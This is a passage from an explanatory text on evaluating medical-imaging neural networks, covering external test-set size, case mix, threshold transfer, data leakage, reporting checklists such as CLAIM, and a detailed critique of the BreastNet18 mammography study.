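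The mix of cases can change a score even if the network and equipment stay the same. One of Kutlu and Çolak's networks detected 92.5% of recordings with aortic stenosis, which causes a loud murmur, but only 5.5% of those with mitral valve prolapse. Its overall sensitivity on an external set would depend mainly on how many recordings of each condition the set contained. In Ren and colleagues' study, 42% of the high-risk patients at the first hospital had blood-related complications, compared with 78% at the second.

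Reporting results separately for each type and severity of disease shows differences in case mix. If the external set is large enough, the developer can also cross-validate a new network on it to see how difficult its cases are for a network trained on data from the same source. A drop in accuracy still matters when case mix explains it, because a hospital with harder cases will get the lower accuracy.

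### How many test cases

For a finished network and independent cases, the formula for the margin of error can be turned around to give the number of cases:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected accuracy and m is the desired 95% margin.

| Expected accuracy | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 |

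A test set of 30 cases is far too small to estimate accuracy precisely. If a network gets 27 of them right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 97%. When there are several images per patient, it is safer to base the sample size on the number of patients than on the number of images.

Showing that accuracy exceeds a required minimum takes more cases than the table suggests. Suppose a hospital wants the whole 95% interval to lie above 85%, and the network's true accuracy is 90%. With 140 cases, the lower end of the interval would fall below 85% more than half the time. The hospital would need about 360 cases for an 80% chance of meeting its requirement.

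Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the network detects, so only the positive cases help to estimate it. The Indiana set had 3,807 radiographs, but only 39 showed pneumonia. At the threshold that Zech and colleagues chose, the network detected 38 of the 39, or 97.4%, with an interval from 86.5% to 99.9%. The other 3,768 radiographs made the specificity estimate very precise but did not narrow this interval. They also did little to narrow the interval for the AUROC of the network trained at both hospitals, which ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

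To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 140 positive cases. Finding that many takes about 280 patients if half of them have the disease, 1,400 if 10% do, and 14,000 if 1% do. For a rare disease, it is more practical to collect positive and negative cases separately, say 140 of each. The positives should include mild and doubtful cases in their usual proportions, because a set of only clear-cut cases would make the sensitivity look too high.

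If the share of diseased patients in an external test set differs from the share in practice, the set does not directly show how often a positive result will be correct in use. For a network with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 82% of positive results are correct when half of the patients have the disease, but only 33% are correct when 10% have it. The developer has to recalculate this percentage for the share of diseased patients expected in use.

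Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for the size of an external test set. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe the usual version as at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. This curve shows how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease.

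Riley and colleagues regard these numbers as a starting point and prefer a calculation for each model. In their example, a model predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of the patients do. If the expected AUROC is 0.77, estimating it with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Measuring calibration precisely requires 949, of whom 408 deteriorate. Their software, pmvalsampsize for Stata and R, does the calculation. A developer who wants to use an existing dataset can instead calculate the precision its size would give.

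The test set size needed to assess calibration matters if doctors will act on the network's probabilities. If they will only see a yes or no, the sizes needed to estimate sensitivity and specificity are more relevant.

### Is a small external set worth having?

At 90% accuracy, an external set of 40 images has a margin of error of about 9 points, wider than the realistic 6 to 8 points for cross-validation on 200 images. Eertink, Heymans and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *External validation*, using simulated lymphoma patients and a fixed logistic regression model. Over repeated simulations, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.07 for external sets of 100 patients, 0.05 for 200 and 0.03 for 500. They concluded that repeated cross-validation is preferable to a very small external set whose patients resemble the original ones.

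This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the external patients resembling the original ones. In the simulations by Eertink and colleagues, both groups came from the same distributions, so testing on these external sets could reveal nothing new. When they changed the mix of patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 with only stage 2 disease to 0.72 with only stage 4. Cross-validation on the original patients would have missed this difference unless the researchers had analysed each stage separately.

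A small external set can also detect a serious failure. A network that is 90% accurate gets at least 24 of 30 images right about 97% of the time, whereas one whose accuracy has fallen to 60% does so less than 2% of the time. Testing 30 images from another hospital is therefore well worth doing before planning a larger study, although 30 images are too few to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%.

### One other hospital is not every hospital

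A large test set from one hospital gives a precise estimate of performance at that hospital only. The heart-sound network that scored 0.985 on one external collection scored 0.601 on another, which contained recordings made with different equipment in different places. Kutlu and Çolak attribute the higher score mainly to the clean, carefully selected recordings in the first collection.

Collecting test images from several hospitals gives a better estimate of average performance than collecting the same number from one. Suppose a network's true accuracy averages 90% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between them. In practice, this standard deviation is usually unknown. Testing 500 images at one hospital estimates the average to within about 8 points, because that hospital may be unusual. Testing 100 images at each of five hospitals narrows the margin to about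 4 points. Accuracy at a sixth hospital could still differ noticeably from the average, so a hospital that wants to use the network should also test it on its own patients.

The threshold for a positive result can fail at a new site even if the AUROC remains high. At the usual threshold of 0.5, another of Kutlu and Çolak's networks detected only 0.4% of the abnormal recordings in the cleaner collection. With the best threshold for that collection, it would have detected 82% of them and correctly classified 98.5% of the normal ones. But finding that threshold required labels from that collection, and the threshold that worked best on the original data did not help. An external test should therefore use a threshold fixed beforehand and report sensitivity and specificity as well as AUROC.

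### When an external set becomes a tuning set

An external set, like a held-out set, stays independent only while nobody uses its results to choose or adjust a model. Reporting the best of 20 networks tested on it brings back selection bias, and choosing a new threshold on the external images also turns them into development data.

Kutlu and Çolak did not use external labels for training or for choosing models. But readers who pick the network that scored 0.985 are using the external collection to choose the best of nine. That network's score also depended on the training run. The 0.985 came from averaging the predictions of five networks with the same architecture, one from each fold. Individually, these scored between 0.825 and 0.991.

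The safest procedure is to fix the weights, image processing and threshold, and write down the main performance measure, before opening the external test set. If the result leads to changes in the network, the revised version must be tested on new cases. A developer with images from two outside hospitals can use one hospital's images to find problems and leave the other's unused until the final test.

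### When no outside images are available

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing images, but they may allow researchers to send the network to another hospital. A colleague there can run it on local cases and send back only the counts of correct and incorrect answers for each class. Public datasets can also serve as external test sets if their labels mean the same thing and the network was not pretrained on them.

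Otherwise, the developer can leave out the images from one scanner, department or period as a fold, as long as each of these groups contains every class. Such groups can differ greatly even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their radiographs apart without error. Leaving out one department would test whether diagnoses remain accurate on its images, though both departments still share a hospital and its labelling practices.

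Waiting for new patients is slower but simple. If a clinic sees ten suitable patients a week, it will have about 140 after 14 weeks, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 90% accuracy. Until images from elsewhere become available, a study can report the network's accuracy at its own site, and should name the hospital, equipment and period the figure applies to.

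## What do published studies report, and what do guidelines ask for?

Readers can judge an accuracy figure only if the paper explains how the researchers split the data, chose the settings and calculated the margin of error. Systematic reviews show that many papers omit these details. They also suggest that many researchers don't cross-validate at all.

### How often researchers cross-validate

The largest count, cited by Eve and colleagues, comes from an analysis by Kolasa and colleagues (2024) of 220 systematic reviews, which together covered 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare. According to those reviews, fewer than 14% of the studies used cross-validation. The true share may be higher, because reviewers do not always record how each study tested its model.

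Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest radiographs and CT scans. Of 319 relevant papers, only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, and 11 of those used cross-validation. Most of the rest relied on a single test set. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in most of the analyses and attributed it mainly to too few COVID-19 patients, poorly chosen performance measures, and the use of one internal holdout instead of cross-validation or bootstrapping. Of the 32 diagnostic studies whose test images they could count, only 6 had more than 1,000.

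Cross-validation is more common in fields where large datasets are rare. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Predict Risk of Recurrence* (Mazo, Aura and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 breast-cancer studies, 17 of which had between 100 and 500 cases. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies with an average of 54 people. Few studies in either review used deep networks. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to recognise invasive lung cancer on CT scans.

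| Review | Studies | Used cross-validation | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61 | 11 | 12 |
| Lemoine and colleagues, epilepsy | 37 | About 19 | Not counted |
| Mazo and colleagues, breast cancer | 31 | 18 | 11 at most |
| Dong and colleagues, lung nodules | 22 | Not counted | 5 to 9 |

The figures from Kolasa and Roberts point to too little cross-validation, not too much. The epilepsy studies used it often, but had other problems.

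### Missing error bars and frequent leakage

None of the epilepsy studies that used cross-validation or repeated testing reported how much their results varied. In the COVID-19 review, 23 of the 37 deep-learning papers gave no confidence intervals. Researchers can report the spread across folds without extra training because they already have the fold scores, but the spread alone understates the error. With 54 people and an accuracy of 90%, the binomial margin of error is 8 percentage points.

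Leakage was even more common, and only eight of the 37 epilepsy studies had at least one analysis without it. Every study that selected features let the test data influence the selection. Five studies had a dedicated test set, but information still leaked into training in three of them. Lemoine and colleagues found no clear tendency for studies at high risk of bias to report higher accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the leaks were harmless, because the studies differed in many other ways and none had a low risk of bias in how it chose its patients.

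Researchers also report little about tuning. Roberts and colleagues excluded 215 deep-learning papers from their detailed review because of poor documentation, and 132 of these did not adequately explain how the final model was selected. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the reported score was the only one obtained or the best of many.

### When "external" does not mean external

Counts of external tests need checking too. Dong and colleagues write that 9 of their 22 studies had external validation, but one of their tables lists 6 and another lists only 5, one of which refers to a comparison with human readers. Several of the nine tests split the cases by date rather than by hospital. The median test set had about 90 nodules, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 90% accuracy, or more if some patients had several nodules.

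Mazo and colleagues count 11 studies with external validation, but in four of them the sizes of the training and validation sets match a 70/30 or 80/20 split almost exactly. One study, for example, trained on 4,513 patients and validated on 1,934, which are 70% and 30% of the total. The researchers probably divided one dataset at random, which would make the validation set an ordinary held-out test set.

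Public image collections can cause the same confusion by accident. Of the 13 COVID-19 studies that reported an external test, one used a collection that already contained its training images. Roberts and colleagues call such collections "Frankenstein datasets" because people assemble them from older collections and redistribute them under a new name. They also warn that a research community can overfit a popular public dataset, even if each team is careful, because everyone keeps trying to beat the best score on the same images.

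### What the guidelines cover

The main checklist for this kind of research is the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), which lists what authors should report, from the source of the images to the study's limitations. The 2024 revision has 44 items, several of which concern data splitting and tuning, as the item list in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* shows. Roberts and colleagues used the earlier version and added their own recommendations.

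| Topic | What CLAIM wants authors to report | What Roberts and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The method of assigning cases to each part | Publishing the actual split and the random seeds |
| Unit of splitting | The level at which the parts do not overlap, such as image or patient | Explaining how each patient's images stayed in one part |
| Tuning | The method of selecting the final model | Setting the decision threshold on development data |
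| Uncertainty | The intended sample size and confidence intervals | Confidence intervals, especially for small samples |
| External testing | Results on external data | A carefully assembled external set of suitable size |
| Number of folds | No particular number | No particular number |

Neither column shows whether to use five folds or ten, and a fixed rule would make little sense because the best number depends on the dataset. Readers need to know the number of folds, the unit of splitting and the number of repetitions.

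Following a reporting checklist doesn't make an evaluation sound. A study that split its data by image can satisfy the item on the unit of splitting by reporting that it did so. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* notes that CLAIM has no scoring system for risk of bias. Some reviewers still add up the items a paper satisfies, and these totals can be misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging, the studies met 73% of the applicable items on average, although none had an external test and only one justified its sample size. Reporting was much less complete in brain-tumour research. According to *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, 138 papers reported an average of 20 of the 42 items in the first version of CLAIM, and the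 description of validation was one of the weak areas.

Other guidelines serve different purposes, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns against treating them as interchangeable. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, including those that don't use images. PROBAST is a tool for judging how likely a study's design is to distort its results. A version for artificial intelligence, PROBAST+AI, followed in 2025.

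In the COVID-19 review, for example, Roberts and colleagues used the original PROBAST to rate each study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. The analysis rating depends partly on whether the study had enough participants. Reviewers usually judge this by the number of patients with the outcome for each input variable, which makes little sense for a network that takes in whole images, so Roberts and colleagues set their own limits. They counted fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as a high risk of bias on this question and more than 2,000 as a low risk. By that standard, a study of a few hundred images can't be rated at low risk of bias for its analysis, however well the researchers cross-validate. They chose these limits by judgement, and they accept that nobody can tell from the number of images alone whether a deep network will overfit.

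### Advice and binding rules

No law requires researchers to follow any of these guidelines, but a journal can require a completed checklist as a condition of publication.

Legal requirements begin when a company wants to sell the network as a medical device. In the United States, the company must often submit a 510(k) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Roberts and colleagues write that the FDA would reject a submission that reported sensitivity and specificity only on the test data, without showing how reliable the decision threshold was. They are describing the agency's practice in 2020, not quoting a rule.

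In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test sets should be independent, with patients, image acquisition and sites considered as possible sources of dependence. A random split of images from one hospital would not meet this principle. The principles are guidance and don't specify a number of folds.

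### Reading one paper closely

In *BreastNet18*, Montaha, Azam and colleagues (2021) describe a network that sorts mammograms into four classes: benign calcifications, benign masses, malignant calcifications and malignant masses. It reached 97.90% accuracy in 10-fold cross-validation, which they take as a sign that it did not overfit. Their paper is unusually detailed, so readers can check much of that conclusion.

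The study started with 1,459 images from CBIS-DDSM, a public mammography collection, and excluded 17 that were blank or showed only artefacts, leaving 1,442. The paper does not give the number of patients. Mammography usually takes two views of each breast, so one patient can contribute several images, and the number of independent cases is probably well below 1,442.

Montaha and colleagues then made seven flipped or rotated copies of each image, which brought the total to 11,536. They state that they did this before splitting the data. They do not report whether the eight versions of each mammogram stayed together, but not all of them can have, because the test set had 2,306 images, which is not a multiple of eight. The four classes in the test set had 667, 636, 480 and 523 images. Apart from an apparent swap of the two benign classes, each number is a fifth of that class's augmented images,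 rounded down. The researchers therefore probably drew the test images one by one from the augmented set, in which case the training set contained, on average, about five other versions of each test image.

They ran the cross-validation on the same 11,536 images but do not explain how they formed the ten folds. If they shuffled the images individually, each test image had an average of 6.3 of its seven other versions in the training folds.

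They argue that the network did not overfit because training and validation accuracy were close in every fold, averaging 98.6% and 97.9%. Such a small gap would be reassuring if the validation images came from new patients. But when the training folds contain copies of the validation images, the gap can be small even if the network does badly on new patients. Yagis and colleagues saw a similarly small gap with brain scans whose labels were random.

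Having other versions of the test images in the training set does not fully explain the 97.90% score, however. On the same split, five other pretrained networks had test accuracies between 76.9% and 96.2%, and the chosen architecture, VGG16, reached only 79.3% on mammograms without image processing. These scores may be lower partly because the researchers froze every layer except the last, so the networks could not adapt their filters to recognise rotated copies. But some networks and kinds of image processing may also make copies easier to match, so these comparisons can't show how much of the 97.90% came from the leak.

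### How the settings were chosen

The paper compares about 30 configurations, counting the six architectures and the variations in image processing, pooling layer, batch size, loss function, optimiser and learning rate. Montaha and colleagues mostly chose between them by accuracy on the test set. With the Adam optimiser, for instance, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0008 gave the same validation accuracy of 97.03%, and they preferred 0.0008 because its test accuracy was 98.02% rather than 97.57%. The difference is about ten images out of 2,306, some of which may be versions of the same mammogram.

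The researchers ran the cross-validation afterwards on the same images, so it is not an independent check on these choices. After they picked VGG16, adjusting the batch size and learning rate raised its test accuracy from 97.13% to 98.02%, so selection bias from those adjustments is probably small compared with what the copies could have added. The improvement from image processing, from 79.3% to 98.0%, is too big to be luck, but it may be smaller on new patients because the researchers measured it on the same leaky split.

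It is also unclear which version they cross-validated. The paper gives the best learning rate as 0.0008, but a table of the final configuration lists 0.001. The last layer receives 25,088 values, so a network with four classes needs 25,088 × 4 + 4 = 100,356 trainable weights there, but the paper lists 50,178, which is exactly the number for two classes. These may be errors left over from an earlier draft, but someone trying to reproduce the result would have to ask the researchers which settings they used.

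### What the 97.90% can support

In an additional test, Montaha and colleagues added artificial noise to images from the same collection, and accuracy fell to 95.87%. That suggests the network tolerates some noise, but they did not test it on mammograms from another source, so the result does not show that it works on other patients or equipment. They acknowledge that a larger dataset and real-world images would be a better test. Their literature review describes a study by Wang and colleagues of six deep networks trained on the older version of this collection or on a mixture that included it. The networks did well on validation data, but their AUROCs were only 0.44 to 0.65 on three unseen datasets.

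The 97.90% accuracy is therefore good evidence only that networks trained on these processed mammograms can classify other images from the same augmented set, most of which are probably versions of mammograms in the training data. Accuracy on new patients could be a little lower or much lower. The margin of error is also unknown, because calculating it correctly requires the number of patients and the number of images from each. It would be 0.3 percentage points for 11,536 independent images and 0.7 for 1,442.

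The researchers, or anyone with the images, could answer most of these questions. The Cancer Imaging Archive distributes CBIS-DDSM with patient numbers, so they could repeat the cross-validation with each patient's images in a single fold and augment only the training images. Training ten new networks would not take much computing time, since only the last layer needs training.
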